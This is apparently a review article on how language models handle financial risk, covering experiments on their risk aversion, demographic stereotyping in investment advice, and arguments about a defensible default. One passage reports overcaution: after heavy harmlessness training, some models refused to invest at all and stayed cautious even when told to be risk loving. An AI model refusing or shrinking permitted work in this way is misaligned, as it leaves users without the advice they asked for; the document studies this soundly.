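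The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose almost as a risk-neutral calculator would. Across all versions of the questions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the calculator's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options, and they were more sensitive than people to whether a question was about gains or losses. Such a model hardly has a default risk attitude in the usual sense, because a change unrelated to risk can reverse its decision. The conversational models' choices also didn't closely match people's. Among leading models, the highest correlation with the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

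Training in mathematics seems to be the main difference between models that behave like calculators and those that don't. Ge and colleagues compared open models with the same base but different later training, and the versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like calculators.

The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to resemble ones where people are known not to choose simply by average payoff. Its statistical checks show that the two groups would reappear if the researchers asked the same questions again, but not how the models would handle very different gambles.

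### How training changes risk attitudes

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually train it to follow instructions, and may add further training in reasoning or safe behaviour. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared small open models at different stages of this training.

The researchers first gave the models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use. In one item, a game-show contestant chooses between 1,000 dollars in cash, a 50% chance of 5,000, a 25% chance of 10,000 and a 5% chance of 100,000. The researchers then gave the models many random pairs of lotteries and looked for the utility function that best predicted each model's choices.

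| Kind of model | Questionnaire score | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 27 to 28 | 70% to 75% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 23 to 26 | 83% to 94% |
| Trained in mathematics or reasoning | 25 to 28 | 60% to 74% |

*(Two models of each kind.)*

All six models scored "average" on the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues describe this as risk neutral, but the questionnaire's average is the average for people, most of whom are risk averse. The models also differ greatly in how they choose, which the scores don't show. A utility function describes the instruction-trained models quite well, but it predicts the choices of the least predictable reasoning model only a little better than a coin flip would, so any estimate of γ for that model would mean very little.

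This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning models behave like calculators, which should make them easy to predict. The study's design may explain part of the conflict. In some of the lottery pairs, both options had the same average payoff. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either, so its choices would look random even if it calculated perfectly. The models it tested were also much smaller than the leading ones.

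Training for good behaviour appears to make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models that were available in January 2025. Each model answered five kinds of question 100 times:

- whether it was risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving;
- how willing it was to take risks, from 0 to 10, as in the Global Preference Survey (GPS);
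- how much of 10 dollars it would stake on a bet with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it;
- which of six coin flips it preferred, from a safe 28 dollars to a flip for 2 or 70;
- how it would divide money between a share fund and government bonds.

The models differed widely, with average self-ratings ranging from 0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta. In the third task, the bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral player would stake their whole endowment. Some models did so, while others staked nothing.

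Answers to the last task can be roughly converted into γ. In the prompt, the share fund returned 4.83 percentage points more than bonds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.93%. Under the one-period formula for an investor without labour income, someone with γ = 3 would put half the money into the fund, and anyone with γ below about 1.5 would put in all of it.

When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models stayed in broadly the same order. The original ranking explained 73% to 95% of the variation in the new one for the share fund, but only about half for the bet. The researchers conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". But repeating the same prompt is an easy test of stability, and the conversational models in Ge and colleagues' study changed their choices when only the order of the options changed.

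Models with higher ethics scores tended to be more risk averse, but this correlation could have many causes. To test whether ethical training itself makes models cautious, the researchers further trained five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, on 178 questions that developers use to promote harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Each question came with a good and a bad answer. For instance, the good answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is a refusal.

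In the same study, a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. A model that had put 50 dollars out of 100 into shares would then put in 46 to 49. The change is small, but several such rises could add up, and some fully trained versions refused to invest at all. The models remained more cautious even when the prompt told them to be risk loving.

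Perhaps the models learned from the examples that they should usually refuse when something could go wrong, which would be sensible for questions about bombs but would work badly for questions about shares.

The caution also affected forecasts. The researchers had versions of Mistral read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict how much each company would invest. Light ethical training sometimes improved the predictions, but heavy training made them too low. A forecast should depend only on beliefs, so this training can change what a model expects as well as how it weighs risk.

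The most carefully trained commercial models may not be the most cautious in every task. GPT-4o's developer had trained it extensively for safety, yet the models in Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok's study, including GPT-4o, mostly priced lotteries at their average payoff. Commercial models get both mathematical and safety training. The mathematical training may dominate when a question looks like a calculation, while the safety training may matter more when it looks like a decision with consequences. No study has tested this explanation directly.

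### Separating perceived risk from the decision

A cautious decision can come from seeing a lot of danger or from disliking danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a simulated drone through wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money among three assets in a changing market.

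In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. Suppose two participants both rate a patient's danger at 70, but one orders rapid treatment and the other lets the patient wait. They perceive the same risk, so the second has a bolder attitude toward it. If the second had rated the danger at 40, the decision to wait might instead come from seeing less danger.

The researchers sorted decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), and fitted this model to each participant's answers:

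log-odds of a decision in category k or lower = θₖ − βx.

Here x is the danger rating divided by 100, θₖ sets the boundary between categories, and β measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. The model predicts an average decision for each value of x. The participant's risk attitude is the average of these predictions over all values of x from 0 to 1, and it lies between 1 and 5.

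This works only if a rating of 60 means the same thing for everyone. Suppose two models would choose identical portfolios in every market, but one rates each market's danger 15 points higher. When it rates a market 60, the other rates the same market 45 and chooses the same portfolio. The model with the higher ratings will therefore look bolder at any given rating, although both behave the same way. If it rates everything high, it will look bolder in all three tasks.

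In the drone task, participants also rated the danger only after the flight, so a model that had just crashed may have rated the conditions as more dangerous than it would have while flying.

### Are the models' attitudes consistent?

Sun and colleagues ranked the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6). The patient and investing tasks produced identical rankings, so they share a column here:

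| Model | Patient and investing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 6 |

The five models other than Grok 4 rank in the same order in every task, so Kendall's W, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is 1, the maximum. With Grok 4 included, W is about 0.62, which is not significant at the 5% level.

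The other five models agree too closely for it to be an accident, even though leaving out a model that doesn't fit after seeing the results is normally a bad sign. Three random orderings of five models would match exactly only once in 14,400 tries. Even if the researchers could have dropped any one of the six, the chance would be at most one in 2,400. So something about these models carries over from task to task, whether it is an attitude to risk or a habit of rating danger high or low.

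Sun and colleagues conclude that an operator who measures a model's risk attitude in one area can expect it to hold in others. That expectation would have been completely wrong for Grok 4, one of the six models tested. Grok 4 was also less consistent within tasks. Among patients to whom it gave similar danger ratings, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with 91% or more for every other model.

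### Do models occupy a narrow band of the human range?

Sun and colleagues found that people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the six models clustered near the human average. They attribute this to training, which they think averages the preferences of the many people who give feedback on a model's answers.

A group of six will nearly always span a narrower range than a group of 100. If scores follow a bell curve, six randomly chosen people span about 2.5 standard deviations (SD) on average, and 100 people span about 5. Comparing the groups' SDs is fairer, but six random people would still have an SD less than half the whole population's about one time in twenty. The models' SD would therefore have to be less than half the population's to be convincing evidence that models vary less than people do.

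Noise also makes the comparison harder. Each model completed 100 trials per task, but people had at most 15 minutes, and one drone flight could take 100 steps. People's scores probably contain much more noise, which makes people look more varied than they are. If half the variance in their scores were noise, the models' spread would have to be below about a third of the recorded human spread.

The models may well vary less than people, since their developers use similar data and methods. But the 50 older and more varied models in Ouyang and colleagues' study covered most of the scale on several tasks. So, at most, the leading commercial models fall within a narrow band. Training may be the cause, but we can't tell by comparing six models that have all had such training.

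### Investment advice from newer models

People ask chatbots for financial advice more often than they ask them to price lotteries. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-5.2 responds to questions that people write about their own finances. If people followed its advice, more of them would own shares, through diversified funds, and they would hold a smaller proportion in shares as they aged. They would also keep larger emergency savings.

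A single γ can't easily describe this advice. Recommending more shares than people hold suggests lower risk aversion than theirs, but recommending larger emergency savings suggests more concern about bad outcomes. People's holdings also don't show exactly what they want, because many never get round to investing.

*AI Financial Advice* reports very similar results for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, which also recommended more shares and larger savings than people had. All three models relied on simple rules for saving and withdrawing money.

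Newer models also give fairly repeatable advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (October 2026) tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mistral Large 4. On average, asking the same question twice changed the recommended proportion of shares by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while changing the household's stated risk tolerance changed it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. Random variation between answers is therefore too small to hide a model's default.

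### Does the advice change with the country?

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a 2026 working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, posed the same portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries, in each country's language. The models recommended nearly the same portfolio for every country, even though their explanations mentioned local conditions. A reader in Brazil or Japan could easily mistake such an answer for tailored advice.

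The choice of model made more difference than the country. A smaller study by three finance researchers, reported by Quartz (2026), also found that several chatbots gave different advice for the same household. Their recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, and their recommended portfolios varied widely.

Language also seems to matter less than the model for judgements outside finance. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared how models judged statements about short stories in six languages. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about five expected from random matching. The count fell to 25 on a second measure, which did not remove what all the models had in common. The study didn't cover risk, but it makes the uniform financial advice less surprising.

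Uniform advice isn't necessarily wrong, since most of the variation in willingness to take risks is within countries. Risk preferences alone would justify only modest differences in advice between countries. Differences in circumstances are a stronger reason to vary it. For example, a generous state pension is a fairly safe asset, much like a steady salary, so people who expect one can afford to hold more of their savings in shares.

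The models handled such circumstances badly even within a country. According to *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, they followed the conventional advice that banks and websites give to small investors rather than the recommendations of academic finance, and ignored what a household owned and owed even when the prompt stated it. This is a more serious fault than ignoring the country, because there can be good reason not to guess someone's needs from their nationality but none to ignore a debt the user has just described.

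An AI's default risk attitude can change when the provider updates the model, even if the user does nothing. Ouyang and colleagues found that models from the same family can differ sharply in their risk attitudes. They warn that if a company has adjusted its decisions to one model, an unannounced update could undo that work.

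## Can an AI infer a user's risk preference from country, gender or age?

An AI can infer a user's risk preference only very roughly from country, gender or age. In the Global Preference Survey (GPS), country, gender, age and self-rated maths skill together explain about 17% of the variation in risk taking. An AI that knew all four would still typically miss a person's score by 0.91 standard deviations (SD), compared with 1 SD if it gave everyone the world average. If it only had to guess whether someone was above or below average, it would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Language models often do worse than these traits allow.

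### How often a guess from group averages is right

Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, s, and A's average is higher by d. Pick one person at random from each group. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with average d. Its variance is s² + s² = 2s², because the two people's distances from their group averages are unrelated, so its standard deviation is s√2. The person from A scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of this is

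Φ(d/(s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The table uses s = 0.95, the typical distance of GPS respondents from their own country's average. If 40% of the variance in the scores is noise, the true s is about 0.71, which is the value used in the last column.

| Comparison | Gap (SD) | Chance that the first person scores higher | After correction for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
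| Man and woman | 0.17 | 55% | 57% |
| Sub-Saharan African and Western European | 0.45 | 63% | 67% |
| 20-year-old and 70-year-old | 0.58 | 67% | 72% |

These percentages are approximate because real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve. For example, many people choose round numbers such as 5 or 10 when they rate themselves.

Combining country, gender and age helps most in extreme cases. If the three gaps added up, a 20-year-old man in sub-Saharan Africa would score higher on risk tolerance than a 70-year-old woman in Western Europe about 81% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because risk tolerance tends to decline less with age in poor and dangerous countries. Most pairs of users differ much less than these two.

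### How models turn small gaps into stereotypes

Researchers use persona prompts to study how models use such traits. These prompts tell a model to answer as, or to advise, a person with stated characteristics. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave 400 short biographies to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and asked whether each person was risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse as an investor. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. For OLMo, the figures were 90% and 16%.

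The actual gender gap in risk preference is far too small for an AI to infer a user's preference from their gender. With a gap of 0.17 SD, about 54% of women and 46% of men fall in the more cautious half of the population.

However, the models may not overestimate the gap by this much, because Liu and colleagues set both to give their single most likely answer every time. With that setting, a model that correctly estimated each woman's chance of being in the cautious half at 54% would label every woman cautious and every man bold. Any system that assigns each user to their most likely category will exaggerate small differences in this way, even if its estimates are accurate.

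The biographies may also have contributed. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote them, and it may have given men and women different jobs and hobbies. In the example Liu and colleagues print, a male software engineer in Dubai is interested in day trading.

The gender gap was smaller when the models chose an amount instead of a label. The task was to split $10 between American shares and government bonds for each persona. Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares for men and $5.11 for women, and OLMo put in $7.13 and $6.50. The gap almost disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure amounts. Liu and colleagues see this as a failure to handle complex tasks, but human gender gaps in similar tasks range from zero to about 0.35 standard deviations, so a near-zero gap isn't clearly a mistake.

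They also tried to train the models to match each persona's risk preference, which they took from the models' own labels in the first task. If the training works, a model learns to treat nearly all women as risk averse in gambles as well.

### A virtual Global Preference Survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeated the GPS with AI models in place of people. Between August 2024 and October 2025, the researchers had eight models answer the survey's questions in the role of about 70,000 of the original respondents. GPT-4o mini counts as two of the eight because it answered once in local languages and once in English. Each prompt gave the respondent's age, gender, region, country and self-rated maths skill.

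In nearly every country, people whom the models predicted to be bolder were bolder on average. When the predicted score was one unit higher, the real score was about 0.21 units higher, but only 0.03 units higher among people of the same gender, age and maths skill. The models therefore added almost nothing to what a simple formula could predict from those three traits.

The models also gave the traits the wrong weights. Among real respondents, the difference in risk taking between people who rate their maths skill 8 and people who rate it 2 is less than twice the gender gap, but in every model it was more than three times the gender gap.

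The gender gap varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed almost none, while GPT-4o's was 0.23 SD larger than the human one. This comparison probably overstates GPT-4o's bias, because the researchers measured each gap relative to the spread of the model's own answers. A model given only five facts about a person is likely to produce less varied answers than real people do, which makes the same gap in points look larger when expressed in SDs.

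The models predicted preferences less accurately for countries than for individuals. GPT-4o, the best of them, reproduced only 13 of 35 published findings about how preferences vary between countries, and GPT-4o mini reproduced one. The predictions were also less accurate for poorer countries, so an AI that guesses from nationality would tend to make larger mistakes about users in those countries.

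### Predicting choices in four cities

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared the lottery choices of people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing with two OpenAI models' simulations of those choices. The researchers gave the models each person's city, age, gender, education and income, then estimated relative risk aversion (γ) from the real and simulated choices.

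| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o overestimated risk aversion in every city, despite an instruction to pay particular attention to average payoffs. By these estimates, people in Hong Kong valued a coin flip paying either 2,000 or 50 at about 470, whereas GPT-4o's choices imply a value of about 130.

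A crude guess that everyone is risk neutral (γ = 0) would be off by 0.41 on average across the four cities. GPT-4o was off by 0.64 and o1-mini by 0.27, so GPT-4o did worse than a guess that used no information about anyone.

GPT-4o ranked the cities in the right order, but it may have been responding to differences between the lotteries rather than using knowledge of local attitudes. The Hong Kong amounts were a hundred times those in Sydney, and in Dhaka and Nanjing both options were risky. The Dhaka sample also consisted only of male taxi drivers, who are a poor guide to Bangladesh as a whole.

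Writing the prompts in Chinese, the participants' own language, made the predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing worse. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the true value of 0.13. Song and colleagues suspect this happened because the models learned mostly from English text.

### When the model knows more about the user

Labels seem to matter less when a model has detailed financial information. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) wrote 43 financial profiles with details such as income, debts and goals, and paired each with names suggesting men and women from ten countries. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored each person's appetite for investment risk from −14 to 28.

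Average scores for different countries differed by at most about one point in every model. GPT-4o had the widest range, from 10.9 for Chinese names to 12.0 for Indonesian ones. Several models gave Nigerian names slightly higher scores than most others, and gender made no consistent difference.

The models made a larger error with cautious investors, scoring the low-risk profiles 7 to 13 points above the target that Chawla and colleagues had set. Part of that gap may come from the target itself, because the researchers used their own formula and a single value for the whole low-risk group. Even so, an error of this kind could affect a user far more than a foreign name would.

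### The gender gap in investment advice

Real users usually write a few sentences about themselves rather than a full financial profile. *AI Financial Advice* tested GPT-5.2 with prompts from about 950 American adults. The researchers simulated two groups of people who followed the advice from age 22, one using only prompts written by women and the other only prompts written by men. They replaced details in the prompts, such as age and income, with the simulated person's own. Both groups had the same luck with jobs and investments.

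Prompts by women led to an average share of risky assets 3.5 percentage points lower than prompts by men. By age 60, people who followed the advice given to women had about 4% (roughly $60,000) less wealth. Women's prompts did not lead to significantly lower savings, so the difference came from how the money was invested.

This gap could have two causes: women may write different prompts, or the model may treat women differently. To separate them, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

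risky share = β₁ × (woman wrote the prompt) + β₂ × (prompt says "woman") + controls + error.

β₁ measures the effect of what women write, whichever label the prompt carries. β₂ measures the effect of the label on otherwise identical prompts.

| Source of the gap | Effect on the risky share (percentage points) | Portion of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts (β₁) | −0.92 | about two-thirds |
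| Gender label (β₂) | −0.54 | about one-third |
| Total | −1.46 | |

The total of 1.46 points is well below the 3.5 points in the main simulation, partly because the experiment leaves out people who mentioned their gender themselves, and the gap among them was substantially larger. The split into two-thirds and one-third therefore applies only to the 1.46 points, and the label could matter more or less in the excluded prompts.

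The label effect is small for any one user, slightly below the smallest random variation that *Same Person, Different Advice* found between repeated answers from other models. But random variation tends to cancel out over many answers, while a label always shifts them in the same direction. If wealth falls in proportion to the risky share, the label alone would cost a woman about 9,000 dollars by age 60. In exchange, she would bear slightly less risk, which she didn't ask for.

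The effect of the prompts is easier to defend, because it depends on what the user wrote. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and bank deposits. Someone with debts may have good reason to invest less in shares. But wording also reflects knowledge. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to a risky share 2.35 points lower, though people can lack the vocabulary of investing without disliking risk.

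The researchers leave open whether the label effect is a reasonable inference about women's preferences or a bias from the training data.

### When is a group average better than nothing?

An AI that ignores a user's traits still applies a default, which may suit some groups better than others. Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Perception Biases in Investments*, found that GPT-4's investment preferences mostly resembled those of young men with high incomes when the prompt gave no demographic details. When the prompt included these details, GPT-4's answers had a 70% correlation with human preferences by income, gender and age. Adding demographic details could bring the advice closer to what an older woman with a low income wants. But the correlation describes differences between groups, and a model can predict group averages well while being wrong about most individuals.

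If an AI knows only that a user is a woman, the average for women is a slightly better guess of her risk preference than the average for everyone. With a gender gap of 0.17 SD, each group's average lies only 0.085 SD from the midpoint between them, so using it reduces the average squared error by less than 1%. Lowering the guess by 0.085 SD for women brings it closer to the true preference of about 52% of them and makes it less accurate for the rest.

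The adjustment must also be the right size. Let g be the distance between a group's average and the overall average, and suppose the AI adjusts its guess by k times that distance. Its average squared error is then

s² + (k − 1)²g².

An AI that ignores the trait has k = 0 and an error of s² + g². At k = 1, the error falls to s². Above k = 2, the error is larger than at k = 0, so a model that more than doubles the real gap between men and women makes less accurate guesses than one that treats them alike, even leaving fairness aside. Sorting nearly all women into a "risk averse" category exaggerates the gap by far more than that.

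Age is somewhat different because it matters for reasons other than risk preference. A 70-year-old has less time to recover from a loss than a 30-year-old with the same preference, and usually has less future pay to rely on. An adviser can account for these facts without assuming that older people are risk-averse. The adviser has no similar reason to give different portfolios to a man and a woman with identical finances and goals.

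### Unequal treatment and the law

Even when a group average is accurate, an AI that relies on it will misjudge people who differ from their group. A woman who is comfortable taking risks will get advice that is too cautious because of how other women answered a survey. Such mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If advisers steer women away from shares, women will gain less experience with investing, and later data on their portfolios will seem to confirm that they prefer to avoid risk.

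The law sometimes forbids using group averages to treat people differently, even when the averages are accurate. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by sex or national origin, and limits how they may use age. These rules don't automatically cover a chatbot's investment advice. The rules that do depend on the country and the service, but a provider can't assume that a real difference between groups makes unequal treatment lawful.

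According to Chawla and colleagues, financial regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore also emphasise a client's own circumstances, such as finances, goals and investment knowledge. *One Size Fits None* tested whether GPT-4o could tailor advice to such circumstances, using 1,000 invented clients. GPT-4o relied on simple rules, much like a decision tree. Giving it software tools improved the diversification of the portfolios, but the recommendations became more alike across clients.

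Telling a model to ignore gender may not work, since names, jobs and wording can reveal a user's gender. A provider can test for this by changing only the name or label in a prompt and comparing the advice, as the studies of GPT-5.2 and of investors' names did.

### Asking the user, or learning from past choices

Asking a single question gives an AI more information than all four demographic traits. Suppose that 40% of the variance in a self-rating is noise, roughly what Bagaïni and colleagues found in long-running surveys. The four traits then explain about 28% of the true variation (17% divided by 0.6), while one answer explains 60%. When two sources have unrelated errors, the best combination of them has an error variance V given by

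1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂,

where V₁ is the variance left after using the traits and V₂ is the variance of the noise in the answers.

| What the AI knows | Typical error (true SDs) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Country, gender, age and maths skill | 0.85 |
| One answer | 0.63 |
| One answer and the four traits | 0.59 |
| Answers on two occasions | 0.50 |
| Answers on two occasions and the four traits | 0.48 |

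Once a user has answered, demographic traits add little. The table shows how well an AI could estimate the preference behind a self-rating, not what portfolio the person should hold. To help with that choice, an AI would do better to ask about the decision itself, for instance how the user would react if savings of 20,000 dollars fell to 15,000 in a year.

Asking users about their risk preference has drawbacks too. Some want a quick answer, and others don't know how they would react to a loss. But an AI can ask one short question, and only when the answer would change its advice.

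An AI can learn a user's risk preference from their past choices instead of asking, but this often requires many choices. A typical behavioural score is so noisy that an estimate based on one is typically off by 0.87 SD, about as much as an estimate based on the four demographic traits.

Real financial decisions involve larger stakes than most experimental tasks, but they are harder to interpret. A third of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* owned no shares, and dislike of risk is only one possible reason. An AI that assumed they were all risk-averse would advise many of them to continue owning no shares, even though they never really chose that.

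The problem gets worse once people follow an AI's advice. Their portfolios then partly reflect the AI's default, and a system that learns from them may mistake that default for the users' preferences. Choices users made before receiving any advice, or against it, are better evidence of what they want.

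## What would a single default cost, and which default is defensible?

In a simple model of investing, a user whose relative risk aversion (γ) is half or twice what the default assumes loses the equivalent of about 0.48% of their savings a year. For large decisions, the most defensible policy is to ask the user and to lean towards caution until they answer. For small, frequent decisions, an AI can be close to risk neutral. Separate defaults for each country would help very little.

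### The cost for one user

Suppose an AI divides a user's savings between a safe account and a share fund. The fund returns μ more than the account on average, with a standard deviation of σ. If the AI puts a share x of the savings into the fund, the certainty equivalent of the yearly return, above the safe rate, is about

xμ − ½γσ²x².

The first term is the extra return, and the second is what the user would give up to avoid the risk. The total is highest at x = μ/(γσ²). A default designed for someone with risk aversion γ_d uses μ/(γ_dσ²) instead. Putting both shares into the formula and subtracting gives the user's yearly loss:

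loss = (μ²/2σ²)(1/γ_d)(r + 1/r − 2), where r = γ/γ_d.

The loss is zero when r = 1. The table uses μ = 5%, σ = 18% and γ_d = 4, so the default puts 39% of everyone's savings into shares.

| User's γ | Best share for this user | Yearly loss from the default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 0.48% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 39% | 0 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 19% | 0.48% |
| 16 | 10% | 2.17% |

The default takes too little risk for the user at γ = 2 and too much for the user at γ = 8, and both lose the same amount. The bolder user, at γ = 2, gives up 1.93 percentage points of average return a year for a reduction in risk worth only 1.45 points to them. The more cautious user earns an extra 0.96 points a year, but the added risk is as bad for them as losing 1.45 points.

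On savings of 100,000 dollars, 0.48% is 480 dollars a year. If the error lasts 30 years, it costs about 13% of what the savings would otherwise be worth to the user. But the error is small for users at γ = 3 and γ = 5, who lose less than 0.1% a year, so an AI doesn't need to know anyone's risk preference precisely.

### The best single default

Averaging the loss over all users gives

average loss = (μ²/2σ²)(γ̄/γ_d² − 2/γ_d + average of 1/γ),

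where γ̄ is the mean of γ. This is lowest when γ_d = γ̄. If a few people are extremely cautious, they pull the mean above the median, so the best single default is more cautious than the median user.

Too much risk hurts a user more than too little when both are wrong by the same factor, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the user's best allocation. For someone who should hold 40% in stocks, 80% is 40 points away and 20% is only 20 points away, so the loss from doubling the right amount is four times the loss from halving it.

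Suppose five users have γ values of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15. These values are invented, but the long tail of cautious people is realistic.

| Default | Share in the fund | Average yearly loss | Largest loss for any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, without borrowing | 100% | 5.7% | 19.6% |
| Median user (γ_d = 4) | 39% | 0.53% | 1.9% |
| Mean (γ_d = 6) | 26% | 0.37% | 0.9% |
| Most cautious user (γ_d = 15) | 10% | 0.60% | 1.4% |

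In the model, each user has one stable γ, has no salary or pension, and never changes the default. The model also treats losing 0.5% as equally bad for everyone, which is an ethical judgement that doesn't follow from expected utility theory. A provider could instead count dollars, which would give rich users more influence over the default, or give priority to poor users, which would give rich users less.

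The result also depends heavily on how γ varies in the population, which is very uncertain. If the estimates for Swedish households are right, a default at the mean would cost the average user less than 0.01% a year. The estimates for Israeli drivers have a mean of 97, even though they imply that most of the drivers are close to risk neutral, so the same rule would put less than 2% of the drivers' savings into shares. A provider would have to limit the influence of extreme estimates before using the mean.

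Any single default favours some users over others, but using the mean also raises the moral objection that it lets benefits to some users outweigh losses to others who never agreed to this. In the example, moving from the most cautious default to the mean saves the boldest user about 0.59% a year and costs the most cautious one about 0.58%. The mean still has both the lowest average loss and the smallest loss for the worst-affected user in this example.

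### Should the default be risk neutral?

The case for risk neutrality is strongest when one designer controls many decisions. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an artificial agent acts for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator.

Suppose a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent such emergencies chooses between saving 100 people and saving 150 on average. The risky policy has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that only risk neutrality is reasonable from the designer's position. An agent that acts for individuals should instead be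 cautious in some cases, or let its users adjust how cautious it is.

Thoma thinks both answers have serious drawbacks. Acting for individuals almost certainly makes the total outcome worse. Acting for designers gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves and can reasonably disagree about.

The argument for the designer's view doesn't carry over to savings, because it holds only when the risks are independent. When shares fall by 40%, they fall for every user at once, so a million risky portfolios don't average out. Users also don't pool their money, so one user's gain can't repay another's loss.

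Thoma's risk neutrality also applies to goals rather than money. An AI whose goal is users' welfare can be risk-neutral about welfare and still cautious with dollars, because an extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. A designer who added up the losses in the five-user example would choose γ_d = 6 and put 26% into shares.

Risk neutrality works better for small decisions that one user faces many times. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a coin flip that wins 1,000 dollars or loses 750. Many people would refuse one flip but accept 100. Each flip gains 125 dollars on average (the paper gives 250, apparently by mistake), and 100 flips would lose money overall only about 7% of the time. An AI agent that makes hundreds of small purchases for the same person is in a similar position, if that person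 could afford an unlucky run.

### Caution until told otherwise

Many people share the intuition that we should take fewer risks for others than we might take for ourselves. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends it with the example of an acquaintance who has hurt their shoulder. The injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle.

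You could reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give the acquaintance ice, even if you know that most people would choose heat. Tastes are different, because learning that most people prefer chocolate could be a good reason to buy the acquaintance chocolate ice cream.

Buchak's rule is to use a person's actual risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise to assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. "Within reason" excludes the attitude of someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident, so the rule doesn't tell an AI to consider only the worst case. In the shoulder example, if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be the right choice.

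In Buchak's theory, risk attitudes involve more than the falling value of extra money. A person can also give less weight to benefits that they receive only if they are lucky. Someone who squares the probability of such benefits values a 50% chance of 100 units of utility at 25 units, although its expected utility is 50. A single γ can't fully describe this kind of caution.

The rule rests on what we owe someone when things go badly. If the heat causes intense pain, the acquaintance can ask why you didn't use ice, and saying that heat might have worked very well is a poor answer. If ice leaves them with moderate pain, you can answer that heat might have made it much worse. Both outcomes need a justification, but Buchak argues that the worse outcome needs a stronger one.

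Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain is also a harm. They reproduce an example from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grew by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. A client willing to take risks would have grounds to complain if their adviser had chosen the conservative portfolio. They argue that anyone who assumes losses matter more than missed gains is already strongly risk averse.

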